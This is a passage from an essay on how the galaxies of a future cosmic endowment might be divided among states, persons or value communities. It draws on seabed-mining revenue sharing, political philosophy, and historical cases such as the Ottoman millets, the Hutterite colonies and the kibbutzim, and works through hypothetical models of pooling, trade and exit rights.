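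That preference is hard to accept if people matter more than states. India has about 156,000 times Tuvalu's population and roughly a third of its income per head. Under the original formula, an Indian would get about three times as much as a Tuvaluan. The geometric mean makes states' shares more equal by taking a square root, which reduces the weight of large populations. India as a whole would get only about 680 times as much as Tuvalu, so a Tuvaluan would get nearly 230 times as much as an Indian.

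### What the Authority has decided

The International Seabed Authority has decided very little so far. Its *Report of the Finance Committee* (2025) records that a new study had drawn on the UN's index of countries' vulnerability, and that a committee member had proposed another formula. The committee then recommended developing a Common Heritage Fund, which would pay for things like research and training, either instead of or in addition to sending money to governments.

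The committee considered a framework for the fund in July 2026, but according to the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026), it was still discussing whether to distribute the benefits directly or indirectly. In its decision on the budget, the Council, the Authority's 36-member executive body, then asked the committee to keep working on the sharing rules (International Seabed Authority, 2026). There is no money to share yet. The Authority had 30 exploration contracts in 2025, but JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026) reports that the Council's March session approved no mining and left the mining code unfinished.

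States vote on the sharing rules as well as receiving shares. The Finance Committee drafts the rules, the Council recommends them, and the Assembly, in which each member has one vote, can approve them or send them back. A member that owes at least two years of contributions loses its vote unless the Assembly excuses it. In mid-2026, 49 members, more than a quarter of the total, were at least two years behind, and six of them had never paid anything. A galactic authority on this model could easily adopt rules that its poorest members had no vote on.

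The amount available to share may matter more than the formula. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet (2026), in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, estimated that if six mines opened by the early 2030s, mining companies would take 98 percent of the revenue at first and 94 percent later, before costs. Under the formula in the 2025 study, the average African country would get $344,000 a year at first and about $3.4 million a year from 2036 to 2056. Brazil would get about $23.6 million a year in the later period, or 11 cents per Brazilian.

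Greenpeace, which opposes seabed mining, commissioned this work, and the projections depend on guesses about an industry that doesn't exist yet. But no formula can turn 11 cents into a large sum. If settlers in space paid a 6 percent royalty on 20 billion galaxies, everyone else would share the value of 1.2 billion, or 0.15 galaxies each, and the settlers would keep 18.8 billion. So a treaty could declare all of space the common heritage of mankind and still leave nearly everything to whoever arrives first. However, space settlers might be able to pay far more than miners, since probes that copy themselves would cost little per galaxy.

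### How large a share for each state?

If a new treaty did give title to states, the 193 members of the UN could each get an equal share, or shares could depend on population, need or contribution. The next table compares what Tuvalu (about 9,500 people) and India (about 1.48 billion) would get if there were 20 billion galaxies to divide. The figures for need use the original seabed formula. Those for contribution use the share of the UN budget that each state pays, which is about 1.1 percent for India and the minimum of 0.001 percent for Tuvalu.

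| Weighting rule | Galaxies per Tuvaluan | Galaxies per Indian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 10,900 | 0.07 |
| Population | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Need | about 1 | about 4 |
| Contribution | 21 | 0.15 |

If every state received an equal share, each would get about 104 million galaxies. Per person, Tuvalu would get about 156,000 times as much as India, where 14 people would have to share each galaxy. The 97 least populous states, which have less than 5 percent of the world's people, would hold more than half of the galaxies. Equal votes in the UN General Assembly are tolerable partly because its resolutions rarely bind anyone. That reason doesn't apply to equal title to galaxies, which would be permanent.

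Shares by population avoid this at the start, but someone has to decide whether to update them as populations change. The UN expects Japan's population to fall from about 123 million to 77 million by 2100, and Nigeria's to double. If the shares stayed fixed, each Japanese person's part would rise from 2.5 galaxies to 4, and each Nigerian's would fall to about 1.25. Regular updates would keep the parts equal, but they would reward governments for raising birth rates and make it hard to plan settlements in galaxies that a state might lose after the next census.

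Dividing by need makes sense for money, since an extra dollar does more good in a poor country, but much less sense for distant galaxies, which nobody needs in order to escape poverty. Need also changes quickly. South Korea was one of the world's poorest countries in the 1950s, and a division based on incomes at that time would still favour it now.

Dividing shares by contribution rewards whoever pays, which may help fund the first missions. Under the UN's budget rates, Americans would get about 13 galaxies each. Tuvaluans would get more, but only because there is a minimum rate. Under the Seabed Authority's rates, where the minimum is 0.01 percent, Tuvaluans would get 210 each. If contribution instead meant spending on spaceflight, the United States and China would get most of the endowment, and countries too poor to have a space program would get almost nothing.

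### The case for states

Giving shares to states has a great practical advantage, because states already have courts, tax offices and population registers, and can sign a treaty and make their companies obey it. Getting 193 states to sign would be easier than identifying 8 billion individual owners. Even a scheme of personal shares would probably rely on states to register the owners and settle disputes between them.

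Another argument, a moral one, is that peoples have a right to govern themselves. John Rawls developed it in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), where he used "a people" to mean a group with a shared political life and a government that answers to it. Rawls accepted that history drew most borders arbitrarily, but thought they were still useful, because an asset tends to deteriorate unless someone is responsible for it and bears the loss if they neglect it. He also thought that a people that looks after its land and limits its population shouldn't have to keep paying for one that doesn't.

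Rawls thought that a country's wealth depends mostly on its political culture and hardly at all on its resources. He therefore rejected permanent redistribution between countries and proposed a duty to help poor societies only until they can support decent institutions of their own.

This is a reasonable defence of Norwegians governing Norway, but it doesn't give Norway a claim to a galaxy no Norwegian has visited. The argument about responsibility might favour dividing galaxies among owners who would bear the losses from neglect, but those owners could be persons or value communities rather than states. And if resources matter as little as Rawls thought, peoples don't need other galaxies to govern themselves.

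### The case against

Charles Beitz argued in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that nobody deserves to benefit from the resources that happen to lie under their country. Rawls had said something similar about talent, but Beitz thought the case was clearer for resources, because a talent is at least part of the person who has it, whereas oil is in the ground where someone was born. He argued that if representatives of different societies had to agree on rules without knowing which resources each society had, they would insist on redistribution so that every society had a fair chance to build just institutions.

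Strictly, this is an argument against unequal shares between societies. It doesn't rule out states as owners, and Beitz's principle for resources would transfer those resources between societies. But his wider view is that persons matter morally in their own right, and that states matter because of what they do for persons. On that view, the 156,000-fold gap between Tuvaluans and Indians needs a justification that an Indian could accept, and it's hard to think of one. Oil states can at least argue that their people have lived above the oil for centuries, but no country has a similar connection to the Andromeda galaxy.

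Even a fair share for a state may never reach its citizens. Political scientists call one version of this problem the resource curse. A government funded by oil doesn't have to keep its taxpayers reasonably content, as one funded by taxes does, and can spend the money on police and political allies. Michael Ross found in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that since about 1980, dictatorships with a lot of oil have been much less likely than others to become democracies.

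Some of the money ends up in tax havens. In *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth*, Andersen, Johannesen, Lassen and Paltseva (2017) compared oil income with bank deposits in these havens. They found that about 15 percent of the windfall in oil-producing autocracies went into such accounts, but saw no such effect in other political systems.

Some scholars doubt that oil itself does the damage. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, some from before they found oil, and saw no general tendency for resource income to make them less democratic. Many oil states were badly governed to begin with. This suggests that a democracy could receive a galaxy with less fear of becoming a dictatorship. But where people already live under a dictator, he would hold their share whatever had caused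 the dictatorship, and the share would give his rivals a strong motive for a coup.

The International Seabed Authority study concedes that governments may not spend the money on their people, and gives this as a reason to fund projects rather than pay governments. A fund might work for royalties, but it would be less useful for galaxies because someone would still have to decide how to use each one.

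A treaty could instead require states to pay every citizen an equal income from their share. Alaska has paid its residents an equal yearly dividend from part of its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016, though, the governor cut the dividend by about half to help balance the budget, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Since this happened in a democracy with independent courts, a dictatorship's promise to pay would give its citizens very little assurance.

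Giving shares to states would also leave some people out. Taiwan's 23 million people have no seat at the UN, and several million people have no nationality at all. Article 140 mentions peoples without self-government, but they can't join the Seabed Authority, and according to the study, it is difficult to see how the Authority could make sure that benefits reach them.

### When a state disappears, or its people leave

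The oldest states are a few thousand years old on a generous count, and even the trip to Andromeda would take millions of years. A state that sends people there will almost certainly no longer exist when they arrive. If a state breaks up, its successors have to divide its assets, and if it merges with a neighbour, the new state would presumably inherit both states' claims.

Tuvalu may soon be a state whose people live elsewhere. Rising seas threaten most of its land. Under a treaty that took effect in 2024, Australia offers residency to up to 280 Tuvaluans a year and recognizes that Tuvalu will remain a state despite sea-level rise. At that rate, everyone could leave in about 34 years. Tuvalu changed its constitution in 2023 to declare its statehood permanent, and the International Court of Justice advised in 2025 that a state doesn't necessarily cease to exist if it loses one of the elements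 it needed to become one, such as territory.

That is a humane answer for fishing rights and passports, but it would produce strange results if each state held an equal share of the universe. If only 100 people remained citizens of Tuvalu, each would have about a million galaxies, and they would have a strong reason to refuse new citizens. A treaty could avoid this by attaching each claim to the people who were citizens on a certain date, and to their heirs. But then persons would be the real owners, and the state would only manage their shares.

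Emigration into space is a harder problem. Under the Outer Space Treaty, a settlement ship remains under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it. That can work for a base on Mars, where a message from Earth takes at most about 22 minutes to arrive. But a state on Earth can't govern a galaxy millions of light-years away, so its title would amount to the instructions it gave before launch.

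The settlers' descendants might reasonably ask why those instructions should bind them. They would share a political life, live on the resources and suffer if the resources were ruined. By Rawls's reasoning, they would be a people with a right to govern themselves, and a long-defunct state on Earth would have no more claim to their galaxy than Britain has to Ohio, which it once ruled.

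## Giving shares to communities of shared values

A value community needs only agreement among its members, whereas a state's authority depends on territory and on people being near enough to govern. People who want the same thing done with a galaxy could own it jointly, whether they live in different countries on Earth or in the galaxy itself.

### How a register would work

Nobody has run such a scheme, but it would probably need these steps:

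1. Founders declare a community. They publish a charter that explains what the community wants done with its resources, and who decides when members disagree.
2. People register. Each person names one community or divides a registration among several, since most people care about more than one thing.
3. A public body sets the weights, for example by adding up each community's registrations.
4. The same body applies a default to everyone who hasn't registered.

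The default for people who don't choose a community could matter more than the rest of the scheme. Italy lets taxpayers assign 0.8 percent of income tax revenue to the state or to one of several religious bodies. More than half of taxpayers usually make no choice, and the government divides their portion in proportion to the choices of the others. As a result, the Catholic Church gets over two thirds of the money, although only about a third of taxpayers choose it.

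Suppose 3 billion of the world's 8 billion people register, and 300 million of them join one community. Under Italy's rule, that community would get 2 billion of the 20 billion galaxies. If a trust instead kept the shares of the 5 billion people who didn't register, the community would get 750 million. The trust seems fairer, because people who don't register haven't chosen to support any community, but somebody would have to run it and decide what it may do with its 12.5 billion galaxies.

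### Stated values or idealized values

People may not register with the community whose values they really hold. Forethought notes that people have strong practical reasons to conform to the morality around them, and that outward conformity can change real beliefs over time. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A secret register would reduce this pressure, but it wouldn't help people who have never thought about how galaxies should be used.

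The alternative is to sort people by the values they would hold after long, well-informed reflection. No human committee could work this out for billions of people, so an AI system would have to do it, and whoever configured the system would have enormous power. They would have to decide how it resolves contradictions in a person's values, how much weight it gives gut feelings relative to simple principles, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far it may depart from the person's current values. Two systems configured differently could put the same person in different communities without either making a factual mistake.

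Advanced AI might let each person run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points. If 70 percent of someone's runs ended at view X and 30 percent at view Y, the sorter could split that person's share accordingly. But whoever chose the mix of starting points would largely determine those percentages.

Many people would also reject the values that idealization produces. In one of Forethought's examples, someone buying a birthday present for a partner suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would no longer think the partner's interests deserved special weight. Few people would choose a different present for that reason. Idealization therefore looks much safer as advice that people can consider before registering and are free to ignore.

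### Islands, charters and shells

The best-known philosophical model is in the last part of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick supposed that anyone could imagine a world and its inhabitants into existence, and that the inhabitants could leave for worlds they imagined themselves. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world they would rather live in. Since people differ, there would be many stable worlds, and Nozick took this as a reason to want a framework for many utopias instead of a single utopia.

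In real life, communities take the place of imagined worlds. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) explains that the framework is libertarian but the communities inside it don't have to be. One might hold all property in common and another might organize public life around worship, provided nobody has to join or stay.

In *The framework for utopia*, the philosopher Bader adds two conditions to Nozick's test. A community that keeps its members passes only if nobody forces them to stay and they lose nothing by leaving. Otherwise they may stay in a place they dislike because moving would mean giving up too much. This seriously limits the test in space, where the next community could be a million years away.

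The political theorist Chandran Kukathas makes toleration the central value in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). In *Plato and Hobbes*, a talk on metaphors for society, he compares a good society to islands that appear and disappear, with people moving between them. He contrasts this with the Soviet labor camps that Solzhenitsyn called the Gulag Archipelago, whose inmates couldn't leave. He argues that norms of justice settle what is right and then enforce it, whereas norms of toleration let people go on disagreeing. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, Norton's (2003) review of *The Liberal Archipelago*, says Kukathas would let minority groups run themselves illiberally but give them no special rights. Critics worry about the members who suffer under such groups.

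Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) describes in more detail how such communities could coexist. In it, a wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Each colony has a charter and any form of government it likes. A central body, UniGov, has an army to stop islands from invading or polluting one another. It also protects each island from unwanted broadcasts. Children are the hardest problem because they never agreed to a charter, so UniGov regulates how communities raise them, teaches every child about the other islands, and flies out anyone who asks to leave. People with no particular preference can live in UniGov's capital, which always admits newcomers.

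These writers disagree about how much the central authority should do. Nozick equated his framework with the minimal state, which does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Kukathas rejects that equation. UniGov does much more than the minimal state, with its own taxes and compulsory lessons. Alexander thought the plan impractical on Earth, partly because Earth has no vast unsettled frontier. Space has one, but children couldn't walk into a UniGov office in another galaxy, so each colony would need its own branch, much like the guards proposed for every probe.

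In the scheme of shells around Earth, one person can have a stake in several shells. The innermost shell is today's world without atrocities such as factory farming. Shells further out offer much longer lives, machine bodies and virtual worlds. In the outermost, matter is arranged to serve values that few people today would recognize. Information barriers would keep inhabitants of the inner shells from learning about the outer ones.

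The scheme's author thinks it is only about 5 percent likely, the product of four estimates: 75 percent that resources go to whichever value communities want them most, 50 percent that ordinary and exotic values carry similar weight when the division happens, 45 percent that holders of the two kinds of values want different resources, and 30 percent that the arrangement lasts.

One reader objected that how exotic people's values are doesn't reliably predict how far away they want to live. Someone might want a machine body and a home near the historic Earth, while someone else might want ordinary human families in distant galaxies. Another objection applies to all four models. If one person sees wild nature as a mass of suffering, and another would experience a fully managed environment as torture, each will hate what the other builds.

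The author replied that such clashes are rare, because people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about its total amount, and so care mostly about distant galaxies. But that focus makes the clash worse if the distant galaxies belong to someone who fills them with wild nature. In his analysis of Nozick, Bader explains why no framework can remove the problem. It may be possible to give everyone the community they want to live in, but not to satisfy everyone's wishes about how other people live. A community that wants no suffering anywhere can't achieve this with its own share, however large.

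### The Ottoman millets

People in the Ottoman Empire long held rights through communities. Greek Orthodox, Armenian and Jewish subjects belonged to religious communities, later called millets, which ran their own schools and their own courts for marriage and divorce. The communities' leaders answered to the sultan. The historian Benjamin Braude argued in *Foundation Myths of the Millet System* (1982) that these arrangements were local and improvised for centuries and became a uniform system only in the nineteenth century.

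Almost everyone in the Ottoman Empire was born into their religious community. A Christian could convert to Islam, but a Muslim who left Islam risked execution until the sultan promised in 1844 to end the practice. Dissenters who wanted their own community needed recognition from the state, which Armenian Catholics received in 1831 and Protestants in 1847.

Many Bulgarians resented the Greek-speaking leadership of the Orthodox Church, and in 1870 the sultan allowed them a separate church. His decree let more districts join if two thirds of their Orthodox inhabitants agreed. Skopje and Ohrid voted to join in 1874, each by more than nine to one. This system came closer to chosen membership than anything before it, though each district still joined as a whole, including those who had voted against it.

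Parts of the system survive, and they show what happens without a default. Lebanon recognizes 18 religious communities and leaves marriage to them, so couples who want a civil wedding often fly to Cyprus. Israel also leaves marriage to religious authorities, so most of the several hundred thousand citizens who belong to no recognized religion can't legally marry there. A register of value communities could do similar harm on a larger scale if people had to belong to a recognized one to have any say over the cosmic endowment.

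### Could persons pool their shares instead?

Nozick and Kukathas are hard to cite in support of communities holding title, because Nozick bases communities on individual rights and Kukathas denies groups special rights altogether. Both views fit better with giving shares to persons and letting them pool those shares. In the worked example, giving shares to persons had the same result as giving them to communities in proportion to membership. If the 180 supporters of Z can pool their galaxies by contract, granting 180 galaxies to "community Z" seems to add nothing.

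Today, billions of owners would struggle to find each other and agree on terms, as defenders of a separate unit could point out. But Forethought expects superintelligent agents to negotiate for people at very little cost and to write contracts that nobody can break. Governments could also publish standard pooling contracts, as they now provide standard forms for setting up a company.

A better reply is that some goods take the resources of many people to produce. Contracts work well for such goods if a community can exclude those who don't contribute. A gym can turn away non-members, and a community that builds a civilization across a thousand galaxies can refuse to admit people who contributed nothing.

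The difficulty comes with goods that people simply want to exist. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilizations, which everyone values a little. Suppose each person values a galaxy of their own simulations at 1 and a galaxy of flourishing civilizations at 1/1,000. Each then gets 1 if everyone chooses simulations and 1,000 if everyone chooses civilizations. But someone who chooses simulations while the other 999,999 choose civilizations gets 1,000.999, so everyone is tempted to leave the civilizations to others.

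A contract that takes effect only if all million people sign would remove the temptation, but one careless refusal would sink it. Lowering the threshold brings the temptation back. In Forethought's model, contributions beyond the threshold are wasted, so a person gains from signing only if

p(mT − 1) > s

Here T is the number of signatures needed, m is the value of a galaxy of flourishing, p is the chance that this one signature is decisive, and s is the chance that enough other people sign anyway. If T is 900,000, the expression in brackets is 899. Suppose the number of other signatories is equally likely to be anything from 850,000 to 950,000. Then p is about 1 in 100,000 and s is about one half. The left side comes to 0.009 and the right side to 0.5, so the person should refuse. Forethought found that contracts of this kind usually fail in groups of thousands to tens of millions of people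 unless the gains are extremely large.

Advanced technology might even let people avoid contributing by altering their own minds so that they no longer cared about flourishing elsewhere. The organizers would then leave these people out of the contract and let them keep their galaxies. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to contribute.

Nozick was more optimistic about voluntary giving. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* asks why people who support compulsory payments to the poor would stop giving if the payments became voluntary, since each payment would still help the same person. It suggests organizing a coordinated start, and expects people to be less tempted to free-ride because they want to be part of the solution. This makes sense if givers value what each gift achieves at least as much as what they give up. In Forethought's example, the giver values a galaxy of flourishing at only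 a thousandth of what they give up, so they gain from the bargain only because so many others join it.

But giving title to communities wouldn't solve the problem either. Someone who would refuse the contract could register a community of one. A minimum size would prevent that, but a million such people could then adopt a charter that lets each of them do as they please. Forethought prefers a government that can tax people for goods that voters support, even though this makes some people pay for goods they don't care about. Such a government could tax persons just as well as communities.

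Taxation might not produce the most widely valued goods. A nationalist who values benefits to the nation 100 times as much as benefits to humanity would rather pool resources with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide. Some people might also spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goods regardless of how much good it does, in which case pooling wouldn't make them spend more.

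People who never choose are another difficulty for contracts. When Sweden introduced individual pension accounts in 2000, it offered more than 450 funds and ran a large advertising campaign, and about two thirds of savers picked their own funds. In *Design Choices in Privatized Social-Security Systems* (2004), Henrik Cronqvist and Richard Thaler found that by 2003 fewer than one in ten new savers picked their own. Most people would probably show even less interest in distant galaxies. But a scheme of personal shares can have a default manager too, as Sweden's did, and the owners could still change their minds later. If a community owned the shares instead, members' ability to change their minds would depend on what the rules let them take when they left.

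Communities may also be better at keeping promises over very long periods. English law traditionally limited how long a person could tie up property after death, whereas a church or a corporation can own land indefinitely. A project that takes millions of years needs an owner that survives its founders. But lawmakers could also let persons sign permanent contracts, and it is doubtful that permanence is desirable. Forethought cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. It also describes Intelsat, the international satellite network, whose founders began with interim agreements and opened talks on permanent ones five years later. The interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

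The pooling objection mostly succeeds, at least when shares follow membership. But contracts can't give a group more galaxies than its members bring. For communities with saturating values, a guaranteed minimum could do this using few galaxies. If 10,000 communities each received a minimum of 1,000 galaxies, that would use 10 million, or 0.05 percent of the total. A community of 40 people would then have 1,000 galaxies instead of 100. Such a minimum is a reason to recognize communities as a separate unit, although founders could multiply theirs by splitting their community.

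### What communities could trade

Once communities have shares, they can exchange them. The EA Forum reference page *Moral trade* describes Greg, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares most about poverty. Paul could give up meat in return for Greg's donations to anti-poverty charities, and each would think the world had improved.

Two communities could do the same with galaxies. Suppose each holds 50 galaxies near Earth and 5,000 remote ones. The Stewards want to live near humanity's origins, so they value a nearby galaxy at 10 points and a remote one at 0.01. The Expanders value every galaxy at 1 point. Each community's scores measure success by its own standards, so they can't be compared with the other's.

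| | Stewards | Expanders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any trade | 550 | 5,050 |
| Stewards swap 5,000 remote galaxies for 50 nearby ones | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Stewards swap 100 remote galaxies for 50 nearby ones | 1,049 | 5,100 |

Both communities gain from either swap. The first nearly doubles both scores, while the second helps the Expanders only slightly. The Expanders would accept anything above 50 remote galaxies, so the outcome depends on how well each side bargains and what it can do without a deal.

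Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* lists other differences that make trade possible. Communities may differ in which kinds of star system they want, how much they care about getting resources soon, and how willing they are to gamble on a galaxy that aliens may already occupy. A minority that cares about digital minds could offer everyone else something in return for treating them well, if good treatment takes few resources. Two communities can also combine their aims in one place. If one wants bliss and the other wisdom, they could create minds that have both.

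If two communities with linear values found a use of galaxies that served both almost perfectly, each would only double the value it gets. A hundredfold gain would require a single use that was nearly ideal for 100 different value systems. Having similar values can also make it harder to find a shared use. Two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because the same act of worship can't be dedicated exclusively to both gods.

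The same negotiation could also give a very different result if it happened a few decades later. People who are still fairly poor might settle for comfort and security and leave most of the galaxies to others, but once they are rich, they may want as many galaxies as they can get.

Trade can also fail when too few people have power, because many values then have no one to bargain for them, or when a majority bans what a minority most wants. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares such bans to laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might see as prohibiting the best experiences people could buy.

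Threats are the most dangerous obstacle. If Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't mind it, she can threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless he hands over some of his galaxies. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world would be better without her. Carrying out even a few threats could ruin the future by some people's standards. Suppose a community thinks a galaxy full of suffering is 100 times as bad as a galaxy full of happiness is good. If executed threats filled 1 percent of galaxies with suffering, that suffering would outweigh the happiness in the other 99 percent. Forethought doubts that every group would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

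Value communities could be unusually exposed to threats. Forethought notes that a group which coordinates around shared goals may become easier to threaten with something all its members dislike. It doesn't expect such groups to end up worse off overall by their own standards, but thinks people who care mainly about preventing suffering might. An extortionist could also use a public register of charters to find out what each community fears most.

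## Setting the terms on which people can leave

A right to leave is of little use until the rules specify what people take with them when they go. They could take nothing, an equal part of whatever the group still holds, or the full share they originally put in.

### What each rule does to a group

Suppose 100 people pool one galaxy each and use up 30 on a shared project, leaving 70. If each leaver takes a full galaxy, the first 70 to leave get one each and the last 30 get nothing. If each leaver takes an equal share of what remains, the first gets 70/100, or 0.7 of a galaxy. That leaves 69.3 galaxies for 99 people, which is again 0.7 each, so it doesn't matter who leaves first.

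| What a leaver takes | Leaver gets | Each stayer's part after 40 leave | Each stayer's part after 70 leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 1.17 | 2.33 |
| Equal part of what remains | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Full original share | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The full-share rule can destroy a group that everyone would like to keep. Suppose the project is worth half a galaxy to each member who stays. If nobody leaves, staying is worth 1.2 galaxies and leaving is worth 1. Once k people have left, staying is worth (70 − k)/(100 − k) + 0.5, which falls to 1 when k reaches 40. A member who expects more than 40 others to go should leave at once. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) describes the same problem in banks, where people withdraw their money because they expect others to.

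Even a small shortfall can start a run. The Reserve Primary Fund, an American investment fund, let investors withdraw a dollar per share. When the bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the fund's losses cut the actual value of a share to about 97 cents. Within two days, investors had asked to withdraw around $40 billion of the fund's $62 billion.

A rule that leavers take nothing prevents a run, but the people who stay then gain when others leave. If 60 members make life so unpleasant that the other 40 go, each of the 60 ends up with 1.17 galaxies instead of 0.7. The temptation to drive people out is even greater if the majority can expel them.

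An equal part of what remains is the best default of the three, but a majority could still spend another 35 galaxies before the dissenters get out, which would cut each leaver's part from 0.7 of a galaxy to 0.35. The group could prevent this by announcing large projects in advance and letting anyone who objects leave with 0.7 first. Many American states give shareholders a similar right to sell their stock back to the company at a fair price if they vote against a merger. Under this rule, a project would go ahead only if enough people were willing to contribute their parts to it.

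It is also unclear whether the finished project counts as part of what remains. If an appraiser values it at 60 galaxies, the group has 130 in total and each leaver can claim 1.3. After 53 people have left, the other 47 hold about one galaxy between them, plus the project. That is fair if the appraiser was right, but if the project is worth much less, people again have a reason to rush to leave before the unspent galaxies are gone. Counting only unspent galaxies would be safer, though this undercompensates people who leave behind something valuable.

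People who leave the pool shouldn't get back the particular galaxy they contributed. Suppose half of the pooled galaxies turn out to be worth 1.5 average galaxies each, and the other half only 0.5. If owners could take back their own galaxies, those with the good ones would leave, and the unlucky owners would have only each other to share with.

### Hutterites who left with nothing

The Hutterites are a Christian group who live in farming colonies and own property in common. The Interlake Colony in Manitoba expelled several members who had converted to another faith, and they sued for a share of its assets. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected their claim in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970). The majority reasoned that the colony, though prosperous, was "merely an arm of the church" and not a partnership, so no member had ever had a right to part of its profits. The Federal Court of Appeal quoted this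 reasoning in a later tax case, *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975).

The tax case applied the same idea to members who stayed. Tax officials had treated five Hutterites in Alberta as if each earned an equal part of their colony's profits. The court held that they owed tax only on the food, lodging, medical care and other support they received, because they had no right to anything else. Under their colonies' rules, new members handed over everything they owned and anything they might later inherit. Anyone who left or was expelled took none of the colony's property, not even what they had brought.

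Good arguments support the majority's decision in *Hofer*. Hutterites join through adult baptism and know the terms, and a colony that had to pay every leaver might have to sell the land that supports everyone else. But Justice Pigeon argued in dissent that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that the colony's rule made this nearly impossible. His argument is more convincing where the leavers have spent their whole working lives in the colony and have no savings.

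Canadian courts have been more willing to protect members against unfair procedures. *Lakeside Colony of Hutterian Brethren v. Hofer*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1992, began with a dispute over a hog feeder. Daniel Hofer claimed to have invented it, but another colony held a patent on a similar one, and he refused when his own colony asked him to stop making it. The colony told him that he had expelled himself by rejecting its punishment, then tried to remove him and six supporters from its land. The Court ruled six to one that the colony hadn't validly expelled anyone, because it hadn't given them proper notice and a chance to answer. But the majority added that the colony might still be able to reclaim property Hofer's group had built up, even though they remained members.

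A value community with the same charter could hold a thousand galaxies and let a dissenter leave without any of them. A court that reviewed only the procedure would give the dissenter a hearing but no share of the community's galaxies.

### How shared property kept people in the kibbutzim

The kibbutzim are Israeli communities that traditionally pooled all income and divided it equally. Members owned no private property, not even their homes, and forfeited their share of the common property if they left. They could still take their knowledge and skills with them, as the economist Ran Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine.

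Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, models the effect. People join before they know how much they will be able to earn. Later, half of them find that they could earn H outside and the other half L, which is less. If the shared property is worth K per member, equal sharing gives everyone (H + L)/2 + K. A high earner stays only if this is at least H, which means that

K ≥ (H − L)/2

If a kibbutz's high earners could make 100 outside and its low earners 60, its shared property has to be worth at least 20 per member for it to keep the high earners under full equality. If the property is worth only 10 per member, the kibbutz can keep them by giving up full equality and paying them 100 and everyone else 80.

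A financial crisis in the late 1980s made it possible to test this. Many kibbutzim had borrowed heavily while inflation was eroding their debts. In 1985 the government brought inflation under control and interest rates rose. Some kibbutzim were left with crushing debts, and which ones depended largely on when they had borrowed. New regulation also ended a system under which kibbutzim guaranteed one another's debts. Kibbutzim that previously had similar living standards suddenly differed greatly in wealth.

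Abramitzky compared 184 kibbutzim, about 70 percent of the total. Richer ones lost fewer members and stayed more equal. A kibbutz of average wealth had a 14 percent chance of keeping full equal sharing, while one that was a standard deviation wealthier had about a 26 percent chance. Differences in wealth explained 14 percent of the variation in equality, and differences in socialist ideology explained 6 percent. Ideology had no clear effect on how many people left.

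Over a fifth of kibbutz members left between 1983 and 1995. In census data, members with at least a high school education were 9.8 percentage points more likely to leave. *Testing Self-Selection in Migration* finds that people who moved to a kibbutz tended to have low earnings. From 1998, many kibbutzim began to pay members partly by what they produced, according to a Cato Institute summary.

Because the crisis was mostly a matter of luck, this is unusually good evidence that shared property keeps people from leaving. But Abramitzky measured wealth after the crisis, and a kibbutz becomes poorer when its best earners leave, so part of the link between wealth and departures may come from departures reducing wealth.

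Advanced AI could make shared property much more effective at keeping people in a community. People who left a kibbutz could still sell their skills, but if machines do all the paid work, H and L both fall to around zero, and in Abramitzky's model any amount of shared property is then enough to keep everyone. A state dividend would let people who leave live comfortably, but it wouldn't give them back any influence over the cosmic endowment.

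The lock-in also did some good. It let kibbutzim insure members against illness, disability and bad luck at work, because members who turned out to be lucky would otherwise have had more reason to leave. But such insurance needs few resources by cosmic standards. The group of 100 could keep 0.05 galaxies from each person who leaves for a common insurance fund and still let that person take the other 0.65.

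### When states separate

States face the same question when they break up. Czechoslovakia split into the Czech Republic and Slovakia at the end of 1992, and its parliament set the terms seven weeks earlier in a constitutional act, Zbierka zákonov's *Ústavný zákon o delení majetku Českej a Slovenskej Federatívnej Republiky* (1992). The act gave land and buildings, along with their equipment, to the republic they were in. It divided almost everything else, including foreign currency and government loans, two to one in favour of the Czechs, who were about twice as numerous as the Slovaks.

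To prevent a run on federal property, the act also barred its transfer to either republic from the day the act took effect until the federation ended, except in ordinary business and a few agreed cases. A joint commission with equal numbers from each side would settle what was left, and the republics had to accept binding arbitration.

Even so, the arguments lasted seven years, according to Czech Leaders' *Whose are the trains?*. Until 2000, the Czech side kept about four tonnes of gold that Slovakia claimed. The two countries were peaceful, on good terms, and had a simple formula to work with. Groups that dislike each other more, or that have to divide things with no market price, would probably do worse.

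The successors of the Soviet Union first agreed to split its debts and foreign assets by percentage. Russia then offered to take over the other republics' debts if they gave up their claims to the assets, and most accepted. This was quicker, but it favoured whichever party could wait longest and knew most about what the assets were worth.

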